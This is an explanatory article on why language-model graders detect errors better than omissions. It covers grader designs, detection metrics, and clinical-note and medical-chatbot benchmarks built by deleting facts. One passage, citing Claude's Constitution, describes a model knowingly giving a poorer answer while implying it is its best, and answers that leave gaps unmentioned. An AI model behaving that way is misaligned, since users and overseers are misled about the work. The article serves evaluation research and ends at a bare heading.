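# Why language-model graders miss what an answer leaves out, and what helps

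## How language-model graders work and what counts as missing content

A language-model grader is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores, compares or approves text written by another model. Research papers usually call it an LLM judge. Developers turned to graders because the alternatives work poorly for open-ended writing. People grade well, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference text, which is a poor way to assess advice that could reasonably take many forms. But graders detect errors in a text far more reliably than they detect what is missing from it, so an incomplete answer that reads well can pass.

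Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its usual name and, by their own account, its first systematic study in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. They also ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and collected about 30,000 votes in a month. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper also found that model graders can favour a reply because of its position, because it is longer or because the grader wrote it. The 80% figure measures agreement with people's preferences, and voters can hardly penalise a reply for leaving out something they don't know about.

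### Four set-ups

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes grading as a function. Its inputs are a mode (grading one output, two, or a whole list), the criteria, the item to be graded and, optionally, a reference. Its outputs are a result, an explanation and sometimes feedback for improving the text. Most graders in use follow one of four arrangements of these parts, or a mix of them.

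The simplest design is to score a single output. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 the user's question and the assistant's reply and told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 then returned a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 10. These criteria don't include completeness. Depth and level of detail come closest, but a deep, detailed answer can still omit something the user needed. Other designs ask for only a yes or no. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on clinical notes that AI had drafted from consultation transcripts. It used both a yes/no version and a 0-to-10 version, and varied whether the prompt mentioned missing information. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* focuses on single-output scoring because some open-ended uses offer no second response to compare.

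A grader can be given a question and two answers, and asked to pick the better answer or declare a tie. Li and colleagues consider this especially effective when the differences are subtle. In principle, it also helps reveal gaps, because a point missing from one answer may appear in the other, but it doesn't reveal points that both omit. Comparison scales badly, since ten systems make 45 pairs, and its results may not match scores given to each answer separately. A grader may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still not prefer the first in a direct comparison.

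In the reference set-up, the grader also receives an answer that someone has accepted as correct, and is told to compare against it before judging. Zheng and colleagues used this for maths problems. Sometimes the grader writes the reference itself. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing graders, includes one design that writes its own answer before analysing the two responses, so the reference is limited to what the model came up with.

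A checklist breaks the judgement into separate criteria. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbot replies to patients' medical questions. In its checklist design, the grader receives the conversation and a criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". The final score is the fraction of criteria met, so leaving out something that no criterion covers does not lower it. Clinicians had written the criteria for one dataset, HealthBench; for the other, a model generated them from the question and a few examples. Under the prompt's rules, a criterion with several parts counts as met only if the reply satisfies every part, but the reply need not include every example listed after "such as".

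### Where the grades go

Benchmarks such as MT-Bench use grades to rank models, and product teams use grades to decide whether a change is safe to ship. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated evaluations on every change before launch. It gives the example of the video-editing company Descript, which moved from manual grading to model graders, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against human judgement. Monitoring after launch is harder because, as Anthropic notes, live traffic lacks ground truth, meaning correct answers prepared in advance.

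Developers also use graders to train models. *FairJudge* (2026) lists evaluation and preference-based alignment, in which developers train a model on judgements about which outputs are better, as uses of graders. A related tool, the reward model, scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score is the preferred one. Missing an omission is probably worse in training than in a benchmark, where it distorts a ranking, because the model is rewarded for incomplete answers and may learn to produce more of them.

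### What counts as an omission

An omission is content that the task, the source material or an expert standard required but the output does not contain. Reiter's *Dont ignore omissions!* describes a patient who tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time. The summary of the consultation leaves this out, which could lead to a misdiagnosis.

Added or altered content, which papers call a commission, is an error visible in the text itself, such as an invented fact or a changed dose. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial note-writing products documented a physical examination in consultations that took place by telephone. A reviewer can point to the sentence that contains such an error, but an omission leaves no sentence to point to. DeLucia and colleagues describe a reply that correctly explains a medicine's benefits but omits a dangerous drug interaction. The patient can't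 tell from the reply that anything is missing, and so has no reason to look elsewhere.

The line between omissions and errors is sometimes unclear. Fox and colleagues checked clinicians' own notes against transcripts and found one in which "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis. Leaving out the doubt changed the meaning of the statement. They counted such overstated certainty separately from both missing facts and outright errors.

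Leaving things out is often the right choice. Most generated texts summarise their input, and Reiter points out that unimportant detail can make a summary less useful. How much counts as important depends a good deal on who lists the facts. For some of the consultations in the study by Fox and colleagues, people wrote fact sheets averaging 24.1 facts. A deliberately naive automatic method, run across the benchmark, extracted about 62 facts per consultation. A good note would seem to omit many facts if checked against the longer list.

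An answer can also declare its gaps. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of five suppliers and receives three, with a line explaining that the other two publish no prices. The user knows what is missing and can act on it. Without that line, the same table is a quiet shortfall, meaning an answer that delivers less than the user asked for and does not mention it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, makes this distinction. Claude may decline part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping with that part. The document's strongest language concerns deliberate cases, in which a model knowingly gives a poorer answer while implying that it is the best it can do. "Quiet shortfall" also covers honest oversights, since the user is equally uninformed either way. If a checklist covers only whether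 supplier four appears, both the declared gap and the quiet one will fail, so a grader that should treat them differently needs a separate item for disclosure.

### Missing by what standard

All of these distinctions depend on first specifying what the output should have contained. Three standards are common: the instruction, the source material, and what an expert in the field would require.

Whether an answer is complete depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose a tenant has a letter from her landlord and asks an assistant, "When is the engineer coming to service the boiler?" The assistant replies, "Tuesday, between 9 and 12." The reply is complete when judged against the instruction. But it is incomplete as an account of the letter, which also says that an adult must be at home and that the tenant should clear the cupboard around the boiler. A housing adviser might also want something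 that neither the question nor the letter mentions, such as how to ask for another date.

Researchers also disagree about what makes an answer complete. DeLucia and colleagues list eight definitions of completeness and related concepts from work on medical chatbots. Some measure how much of a reference answer the reply covers. One requires the reply to address every question the patient asked. Under others, including the one they adopt, a reply is incomplete if the patient might put off treatment or choose something unsafe because of what it leaves out. Applying that definition still requires a cut-off. They counted a HealthBench reply as complete if it met three quarters of the clinicians' criteria, and a reply in their other dataset as complete if its worst omission was mild.

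What counts as missing depends partly on the type of task. Reiter observes that in translation, one can assume that everything in the source belongs in the output. There is no such rule for summaries and research reports. Anthropic notes that a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report each need a different definition of "comprehensive", and suggests coverage checks that define the key facts a good answer must include. It also says that for a task to be well specified, two domain experts working independently should reach the same pass or fail verdict. This is useful to check before blaming a grader. If the experts would not agree, a disagreement between the grader and a human reviewer may be about the standard, in which case changing the model will not settle it.

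### Measuring a grader

With a standard in place, one can test a grader on outputs whose faults are already known. The most controlled test uses pairs. The tester takes a sound output, removes one required element, and keeps the original as the clean twin. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed version below its clean twin, counting ties as half:

paired discrimination = (pairs with the flawed output lower + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

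Suppose that, over 100 pairs, a grader scores the flawed version lower 30 times, higher 20 times, and the same 50 times. Counting each tie as half, the result is (30 + 25) ÷ 100 = 0.55, where chance is 0.5. Fox and colleagues treat this measure as an upper limit on a grader's capability, because a grader in actual use never has the other version of the answer.

In use, a grader receives one output at a time and either flags it or lets it through. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that flags everything detects every flawed output. DeLucia and colleagues had a similar problem. To catch 90% of incomplete replies with their graders, clinicians would still have had to review 90 to 92% of all replies, roughly as many as if they had selected replies at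 random.

A grader's detection rate and false-alarm rate together make up its operating point. A grader that returns scores has many operating points, one for each threshold. In their single-call scored designs, Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored 7 or below. Raising the threshold to 8 could flag more flawed notes and more sound ones, but not fewer of either. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises all the thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the grader ranks a randomly chosen flawed output as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, and chance is again 0.5. For a grader that returns only yes or no, it reduces to (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2. Unlike paired discrimination, AUC compares outputs that also differ in topic, length and style, which is closer to what a deployed grader has to do.

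AUC is also the figure to check when someone claims to have improved a grader. A new prompt may raise the detection rate only because it makes the grader flag more often, in which case false alarms also rise and AUC stays about the same.

A hypothetical example shows what the two rates mean for the person reading the flags. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are incomplete and 900 are complete.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
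|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 40% | 25% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 3% |
| Incomplete outputs flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Complete outputs flagged | 270 | 27 |
| All flags | 310 | 52 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 48% |
| Incomplete outputs among those passed | 60 of 690 (8.7%) | 75 of 948 (7.9%) |
| AUC from this operating point | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Grader A finds 15 more incomplete outputs than Grader B, but a reviewer has to read 310 flagged outputs to get them, nearly eight for each one that is actually incomplete. With Grader B, the reviewer reads about two for each incomplete one, and picking outputs at random would take about ten. People who find that seven flags in eight are wrong tend to stop reading flags carefully, and then they miss the extra incomplete outputs that Grader A found.

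A also does worse than B when review time is no constraint. A reviewer could match A's workload by checking B's 52 flagged outputs and another 258 drawn at random from those B passed. The random draw should turn up about 20 more shortfalls, for a total of about 45 compared with A's 40. A's higher detection rate therefore comes mostly from flagging more outputs.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common shortfalls are, which the detection and false-alarm rates do not reflect. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were incomplete, 57% of A's flags and 89% of B's would be correct, with no change in either grader. In a test set built from pairs of one complete and one flawed output, half the outputs are flawed, so the share of correct flags will be higher than the same grader would achieve where shortfalls are rarer.

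## Testing a grader with content removed on purpose

To measure how often a grader misses omissions, a tester needs outputs with known gaps. The gaps in real outputs are rarely known, since someone has to find them first and may overlook the same things the grader does. Testers therefore create gaps by listing the facts an output must contain, producing an output that contains them, and deleting one. They then check that the fact is gone and see whether the grade falls.

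Editing an output to see whether the grade changes is an established way to test graders. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in answers and found that graders sometimes mentioned an error in their written explanations but did not lower the score. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing graders, specifies in advance how each type of edit should change the verdict and what checks the edited text must pass.

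Fox and colleagues applied the method to missing content. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, contains 500 pairs of clinical notes. In 298 pairs, one version lacks a fact, and in the other 202, one version has something added or altered. They also published a detailed record of the problems they had building it, most of which would probably arise in other fields too.

### Listing the required facts

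An expert's answer may be incomplete too. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes from public datasets with the transcripts of the medical consultations they described. The model found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57, a set of British consultations with actors as patients, and 7.1 in ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American ones. Missing facts were the most common kind. The model was a strict auditor, and the PriMock57 notes are terse by design, so some of those facts were probably left out on purpose. But even if half the discrepancies were the model's mistakes, about four or five per note would remain, far too many for the notes to serve as an answer key.

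The team built its lists from the transcripts instead. A model read each transcript without seeing any note, which kept the list from repeating the note's omissions. It wrote one fact per item, with a supporting quotation of at most 25 words, and kept any ambiguity in what the speakers said. Three more model calls then checked each list, one for facts the transcript did not support, one for trivia and important omissions, and one for anything from outside the transcript. A list with a material problem got one revision. If the problem remained, the team almost always dropped the list.

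This worked on invented consultations, but on real recordings 19 of the 57 PriMock57 lists failed. Speech recognition had garbled parts of the transcripts, and the model stated garbled passages confidently as facts. It also included small talk in the lists. The model had also been given a line from the actors' briefing cards, which described what the actor was supposed to complain of rather than what happened in the consultation. After corrections, and a rule that let the team delete some disputed items, only four lists failed.

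To check for completeness, the team used consultations it had written itself, along with lists of the required facts. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on those lists. Its own lists averaged 42.4 facts, compared with 24.1 for the human lists, so a further step kept only facts without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient. The model also found 13 such facts that the human lists had missed, in 7 of the 30 consultations.

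### A clean version to cut from

The clean copy has to contain everything on the list, or a grader that correctly notices an existing gap will be marked wrong for a false alarm. Fox and colleagues had a model repair the clinicians' notes with the smallest edits that would fix each material discrepancy, so that the notes still read like the same clinician's work. PriMock57 notes needed nearly 19 edits each. Even after the repairs, 17 of the 98 notes failed the strictest check, and the team kept them and logged the failures.

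On a set of 47 clean notes, one of the study's detection methods raised a single false alarm, for the missing fact "patient is aged 74". The age is in the transcript but nowhere in the repaired note. A physician on the team agreed that it was missing but judged the omission too minor to justify the flag, so it still counted as a false alarm.

### Removing one fact and checking that it has gone

Deleting a fact from a note requires finding every place where it appears. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts across their clean notes and found that 574 of them (32%), including important ones, appeared in more than one place. A second model corrected the map for 419 facts by adding a location, removing one, or changing which mention counted as the main one.

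Most removals were plain deletions, some with a small repair afterwards. One deletion left "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling.", and the repair only fixed the punctuation. Two models from different companies then checked each edited note, with a third call to settle disagreements. For a complete removal, they asked four things:

- whether any mention of the fact survived;
- whether every deleted passage had in fact stated it;
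- whether the note had lost any other fact;
- whether it still read naturally.

If the answer still mentions the removed fact elsewhere, it may not really omit it. If the edit removes other facts too, the grader may react to their absence instead. A clumsy cut can also let the grader detect the editing rather than the missing fact.

Only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed. In 29 of the 55 failures the fact remained in some form, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally (some failed for more than one reason). During an earlier round, a checker rejected one removal because the note's closing impression still contained "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today". Badly chosen targets caused other failures. A target such as "the past surgical and medical history" covers several facts and can't be deleted cleanly, so single statements make better targets. The team excluded every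 failed pair instead of repairing it, which keeps doubtful omissions out of the test but makes the set smaller.

The checking models saw the edited note but not the transcript. When the team included the transcript, the checker rejected valid removals because the fact still appeared there. Mapping, removal and checking cost about $197 in model calls, most of it for mapping.

Other test-builders use similar checks. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests graders of answers based on retrieved documents, changes a value in every passage that states or implies it, then checks that neither the old value nor any context that would reveal it remains. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), people reviewed 500 reworded answers for lost content and other faults. A tester with a few dozen pairs can check them all by hand.

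### Surviving traces

Because facts recur, a test with only complete removals would leave out a common kind of gap. Fox and colleagues therefore also removed facts partially, deleting the main statement but leaving a trace. A fragment trace is a leftover piece of the statement or its neighbour. A restatement trace is a second, independent mention, usually elsewhere in the note. Partial removals passed verification more often than complete ones, in 114 of 151 attempts. For 45 facts, the benchmark has two pairs at different trace levels, so a tester can vary the trace while keeping the fact the same.

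When a deleted fact is restated elsewhere in the note, it is debatable whether the fact is missing. In 55 of the 61 restatement pairs, the surviving mention is under a different heading from the deleted one, so a doctor who reads to the end will often find the result even though it is gone from the examination section. A grader that passes such a note is arguably right, but a grader that passes a note with no trace of the fact is wrong. A single detection rate would hide this difference, so each trace level needs separate results.

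The labels are approximate. Each newly built partial pair should have had exactly one surviving mention, but the checkers found more than one in 71 of the 151 attempts.

### Grading how much a loss matters

A grader that overlooks a drug allergy is worse than one that overlooks a pleasantry, so each removed fact needs a severity grade. Models gave unstable grades without written guidance. Two models graded the same 171 items and agreed on 66% of them, which sounds respectable until one allows for luck. Cohen's kappa makes that allowance:

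kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each grader uses each grade, since two graders who call most items critical will often match by accident. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues report a kappa of 0.18 for the two models, which implies that chance would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One model graded 52 items "supporting", the middle grade, and the other graded 37 of those "critical".

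The team then wrote a rubric with examples and a fixed order of questions. An error is critical if it would plausibly change what a clinician does next, if it removes a safety net, or if it creates a hidden risk. An error that only weakens the record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral. With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.66.

The rubric was not the only change between those two figures. The 0.18 comes from successive versions of one company's model on 171 items, and the 0.66 from two companies' models on 683. When the team used the rubric in the original, harder matching design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement. The rubric also made the grades harsher. On the same 472 items, one model family graded 64% as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. In a blind check of 20 facts, a physician on the team matched the models'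 grade on 14 and differed by one step on the rest, usually giving a milder grade. Where the two models disagreed, the benchmark uses the lower grade.

The benchmark reserves a few pairs from consultations that the team had used for developing prompts. The remaining 293 omissions divide as follows.

| What survives | Critical | Supporting | Peripheral | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 36 | 29 | 150 |
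| A fragment | 44 | 34 | 8 | 86 |
| A restatement | 22 | 33 | 2 | 57 |
| All | 151 | 103 | 39 | 293 |

Two peripheral restatements are too few to estimate a rate. A tester who wants results by both severity and trace has to plan for enough cases of the rarest combination before building the test.

### Control pairs

A grader that gives an incomplete note the same score as the intact version may have trouble with omissions specifically, or it may be a poor grader in general. Testing it on pairs with added or altered content helps show which. The clinical benchmark includes 95 additions and 107 alterations for this purpose, and the graders Fox and colleagues tested generally did far better on these than on omissions.

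All 202 controls come from an earlier build, in which a model rewrote the notes, while most omission pairs come from the later deletion method. The difference in results could therefore partly reflect how the team made the pairs. When the team repeated the comparison for their best basic design using only omission pairs from the later method, the difference grew slightly. This makes the build an unlikely explanation, though it can't rule out an effect on the controls themselves.

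Edits that should not change the grade are also useful. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) changes layout, paraphrases, and lengthens or shortens responses while keeping their content. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, graders marked down a significant number of harmless edits. Shortening matters most in an omission test because deleting a fact also makes the output shorter. A grader that gives long answers higher grades may appear to detect omissions when it is only responding to length. The clinical benchmark has no length controls, but a tester can add some by cutting about as many words as the omission removes, without losing any required fact.

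### From pairs to single outputs

Paired discrimination is a ceiling because comparing two versions of the same output cancels everything else that affects the score. Suppose a grader gives three complete notes 9.0, 8.2 and 7.4, and their incomplete versions 8.8, 8.0 and 7.2. Each incomplete note scores below its complete version, so paired discrimination is 1.0. But no single threshold works well. Flagging every note at 8.8 or below catches all three incomplete notes but also flags two of the three complete ones, while flagging at 7.2 or below catches only one incomplete note. The AUC is 0.67, because the incomplete note scores lower in six of the nine possible pairings of an incomplete note with a complete one. The detection and false-alarm rates on single outputs are therefore the figures that matter in use.

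The tester should fix that threshold before seeing the test results. With a few dozen clean outputs, some threshold will look good by luck, and if the tester chooses it afterwards, the reported rate will partly reflect that luck. Choosing a prompt by its results carries the same risk. Fox and colleagues used an automatic optimiser to rewrite a grading prompt. The winning version flagged 2 of 22 clean notes (9.1%) during development, but 21.9% over two runs on 112 clean notes that the optimiser had not used. The team fixed thresholds in advance for the ordinary graders, but set the flagging rules for its two most successful methods after looking at results. The rates that the study reports for those two methods deserve more caution, even though the team also tried the rules on further data.

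The number of pairs overstates how much evidence there is. The 495 evaluation pairs come from 112 consultations, and pairs from the same consultation share a transcript, a fact list and a clean twin. A confusing transcript can therefore make the grader fail on all of them, so development and test sets should never share a consultation. For the same reason, the team estimated uncertainty by resampling whole consultations. They drew 112 at random, allowing repeats, recomputed the result, and repeated this thousands of times to see how much the result varied.

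Running a grader again on the same notes doesn't add independent evidence. For two grader designs, pooling three runs put the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at 2.7 and 3.3 standard errors. Counting each note once reduced the gap to 1.2 and 1.7 standard errors, small enough to be due to chance.

Small sets of clean outputs cause a further problem. The method that flagged the missing age raised one false alarm in 47 clean notes, a rate of 2.1%. The usual rough interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −2.0% to 6.3%, and a negative rate is impossible. The Wilson interval handles small counts better. For a rate p measured on n outputs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

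centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.06214 ÷ 1.08174 = 0.0574

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.02963 ÷ 1.08174 = 0.0537

The interval runs from 0.4% to 11.1%. Over 1,000 sound outputs, that could mean anywhere from 4 to 111 false flags. The upper end also exceeds 10%, the highest false-alarm rate that Fox and colleagues consider usable. On the full set of 112 clean notes, the method raised three false alarms, which narrows the interval to between 0.9% and 7.6%. Ten false alarms in 500 notes would narrow it further, to between 1.1% and 3.6%. The same formula gives an interval of about 3% to 28% for the optimised prompt's 2 in 22, so its later rate of 21.9% is unsurprising.

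### How planted gaps differ from real ones

A planted omission is a single known gap in an otherwise repaired text, whereas models leave several gaps at once and often lose a detail by being vague. For example, a note may record that the doctor ordered blood tests without naming the suspected condition. Deletion imitates this poorly because it leaves the surrounding sentences unchanged. The verification step may also favour facts that are easy to delete cleanly.

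Fox and colleagues measured part of the difference by running three graders on 261 notes from commercial products. Their fact-by-fact method, in which the grader receives a list of facts and gives a separate verdict on each, found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 in the planted test. The false-alarm rates of their two best methods rose seven- and eightfold when they kept the benchmark's thresholds. Some of those alarms were probably correct, because reviewers had found nothing wrong with the "clean" notes but had not confirmed that they were complete.

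It is also unclear whether the planted omissions match what clinicians would call a documentation failure. The benchmark tests whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, a stricter standard than adequate documentation. Models produced nearly everything in the benchmark except the transcripts, and the physician who checked samples was an author of the study. The authors also sell evaluation tools, although they released the pairs, prompts and judgements for others to inspect. A team can use planted pairs to compare graders and find which kinds of gap they miss, but it should set the flagging threshold on its own system's outputs, after people have checked a sample of them against the source.

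## What graders catch and what they miss

Fox and colleagues asked a grader to score clinical notes for accuracy and completeness. It flagged 59% of the notes with added or altered content, but only 4.7% of the notes with a missing fact. It also flagged 5.7% of the notes with nothing missing, so its flags did not help identify omissions.

### Eight basic designs

That grader was one of eight that the team built by varying whether the prompt covered accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether the grader gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the team asked it once or averaged eight answers after trimming the extremes. All eight used the same GPT-family model, with reasoning switched off and a tight limit on answer length, to match the cost and speed of graders in live products. Each judged every note three times.

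| Prompt asks about | Answer | Times asked | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate | AUC, omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.503 |
| Accuracy | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% | 0.512 |
| Accuracy | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.549 |
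| Accuracy | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% | 0.549 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.542 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.562 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.573 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.575 |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination ranges from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four of the designs included no question about missing content, so their scores near 0.5 on omissions are unsurprising. The four that did include one are a fairer test, and they scored only 0.54 to 0.63.

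Many of the misses were ties. The best grader design scored the incomplete note below the complete version in 43% of pairs, gave both the same score in 41%, and scored the incomplete note higher in the remaining 16% or so.

None of the eight designs was usable on single notes. Two flagged about 40% of incomplete notes but also nearly a third of intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The scored designs flagged few notes, whether incomplete or intact. Moving their threshold would not have helped, because AUC, which covers every threshold, never rose above 0.575.

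The best design's paired discrimination varied with how much of the removed fact survived and how important the fact was. It was 0.690 when no trace remained, 0.607 when a fragment remained and 0.526 when the note restated the fact elsewhere. By severity, it was 0.683 for critical facts, 0.586 for supporting ones and 0.568 for peripheral ones. Even the figure for critical facts was far below the 0.939 the grader reached on added or altered content. A grader is arguably right to pass a note that restates the fact elsewhere, so the 0.690 for complete removals is probably the fairest single figure for this design.

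The effect of surviving traces is less certain than it appears from those numbers. The team removed some facts completely in one version and partially in another. For these facts, the designs' flag rates did not differ reliably between the two versions after correction for 24 comparisons.

Fox and colleagues tested whether the graders did well on added and altered content only because models had planted those errors clumsily. They ran their best design on 300 texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts whose errors physicians had labelled. The AUC was 0.811, even though the grader had no transcript to compare against, whereas the same design scored 0.575 on omissions. The omission labels have no comparable outside check, because MEDEC contains only wrong statements.

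The study is a preprint, and the authors' company, Composo, runs a grader of this kind in production. They also recommend a method they designed, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary graders fall short. In their favour, they tested their own production grader and published its poor results.

### Other graders and a second model family

The team tested several fuller graders on the same notes to see whether the weakness was limited to such minimal designs. They also reran two of the eight designs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to see whether it was limited to one company's model.

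| Grader | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composo's production grader | 0.886 | 0.518 | 16.4% | 12.1% |
| G-Eval | 0.890 | 0.568 | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.744 | 0.647 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Hand-written omission prompt | 0.754 | 0.639 | 8.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini, accuracy, yes/no, asked once | 0.951 | 0.551 | 13.0% | 2.7% |
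| Gemini, accuracy and completeness, score, asked once | 0.961 | 0.683 | 19.9% | 2.1% |

Under the production grader's prompt, omissions are not errors, so its result of 0.518 is roughly as expected. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised the result only to 0.556. G-Eval, a widely used method, scores several qualities separately, but it still uses an open question about the whole note for each one. Its results resemble those of the simple designs.

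The checklist grader, in which a model wrote items from the transcript and then answered each one, had a much narrower gap between how well it caught omissions and how well it caught added or altered content. So did the hand-written prompt, which included eight worked examples about omissions. But neither was much better at catching omissions than the best simple design, and the gap narrowed mostly because both were worse at spotting added or altered content. Only one of these graders did better on omissions than on added or altered content. It checked about 62 separate facts per consultation, but it also flagged 98.7% of the intact notes.

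Gemini showed the same asymmetry, but its scored design flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and only 2% of the intact ones, with a clear gap in each of three runs. With the identical prompt, the GPT-family model had flagged slightly fewer incomplete notes than intact ones. Counting any score below a perfect 10 as a flag would have let Gemini detect 44.9% of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of 9.6%. That result deserves caution because the team found the threshold by searching the results, and it works only while the model gives intact notes exactly 10.

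Gemini may be the better grader, but the comparison can't establish that, because Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off and ran at the minimal setting, while the other model used none. The claim that ordinary graders can't detect omissions on single notes holds for one model family at tight settings, so a team choosing a grader should test the models it is considering. Gemini was still much worse at catching omissions than added or altered content. At the threshold where it caught a fifth of the omissions, it flagged 91% of the notes with added or altered content.

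Results on notes from commercial products are harder to interpret. The best of the eight designs flagged 26 of 87 notes with a verified omission (30%) and 17 of 174 notes in which reviewers had found no problem (10%). The 87 notes contained 284 verified problems of all kinds, an average of more than three each, and the grader returned only a score, so many of the 26 flags may have been caused by an invented or altered fact in the same note rather than the omission.

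### Omissions in medical chatbot answers

DeLucia and colleagues studied omissions that arose naturally, rather than planted ones, in chatbot answers to patients' questions. A grader of clinical notes has the transcript to check against, but these answers have no source document, so the grader has to work out what they should have contained.

They tested three models: Llama 3.3-70B, GPT-5 Mini, and OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama with extra biomedical training. Each model used three rubrics. With the simplest, it judged whether the answer left out anything it shouldn't have, and chose one of three options for how much the omission mattered. The second was a five-point scale based on potential harm, and the third was the checklist design.

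The answers came from two datasets. MedExpert has 540 chatbot answers to 108 questions that clinicians wrote about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed the omissions in each answer, and 34% of the answers counted as incomplete. The second dataset was 1,281 single-question conversations from HealthBench, and 77% of the answers in them counted as incomplete.

On MedExpert, AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. On HealthBench, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, excluding one set of results discussed below. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best. OpenBioLLM never beat Llama by more than 0.01 in these comparisons, so its biomedical training didn't help.

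The HealthBench labels are weaker evidence than the MedExpert labels because, although clinicians wrote the criteria, GPT-4.1 judged which ones each answer met. When DeLucia and colleagues gave the checklist graders those same criteria, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They exclude these figures as circular, since the graders were largely repeating the procedure that had produced the labels. Mistakes by GPT-4.1 could also make the other graders look worse than they are, but they can't fully explain the poor results, because the graders did even worse on MedExpert, where the labels came directly from clinicians.

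The HealthBench standard is also demanding. More than three quarters of the answers fell short of the cut-off, even though they were the dataset's own "ideal" answers. A grader that passed one of those that fell short may have been applying a reasonable but looser standard.

### How a better F1 can hide an unchanged grader

A common way to improve a grader is to put a few worked examples in its prompt, known as few-shot prompting. DeLucia and colleagues did this with answers that clinicians had scored, and also told the grader to search actively for missing content. The results look impressive when measured by F1, a popular score that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

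F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

For Llama with the five-point scale on HealthBench, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.75, while AUC went from 0.65 to 0.64. The detection rate had risen from 27% to 68%. The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but they follow from the precision (0.91 before and 0.83 after) and the 77% of answers that were incomplete. With the examples:

false-alarm rate = 0.68 × 0.77 × (0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 0.47

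Without the examples, the same calculation gives about 9%. The examples made the grader flag 41 percentage points more of the incomplete answers and about 38 points more of the complete ones, so they barely improved its ability to tell the two apart.

F1 rewards this because it gives no credit for correctly passing a complete answer. On HealthBench, a grader that flagged every answer without reading it would have a precision of 0.77 and a detection rate of 1, for an F1 of 0.87. The best F1 outside the circular comparison was 0.83. On MedExpert, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.51, and the best grader reached 0.52.

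With examples, F1 rose by an average of 0.26 and AUC by about 0.02 across all 12 comparisons. The paper slightly overstates the case when it describes AUC as flat in every comparison. On HealthBench with the three-point scale, Llama's AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, while GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58. The examples may have helped one grader and harmed another, but they did not consistently improve AUC.

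### Agreeing for different reasons

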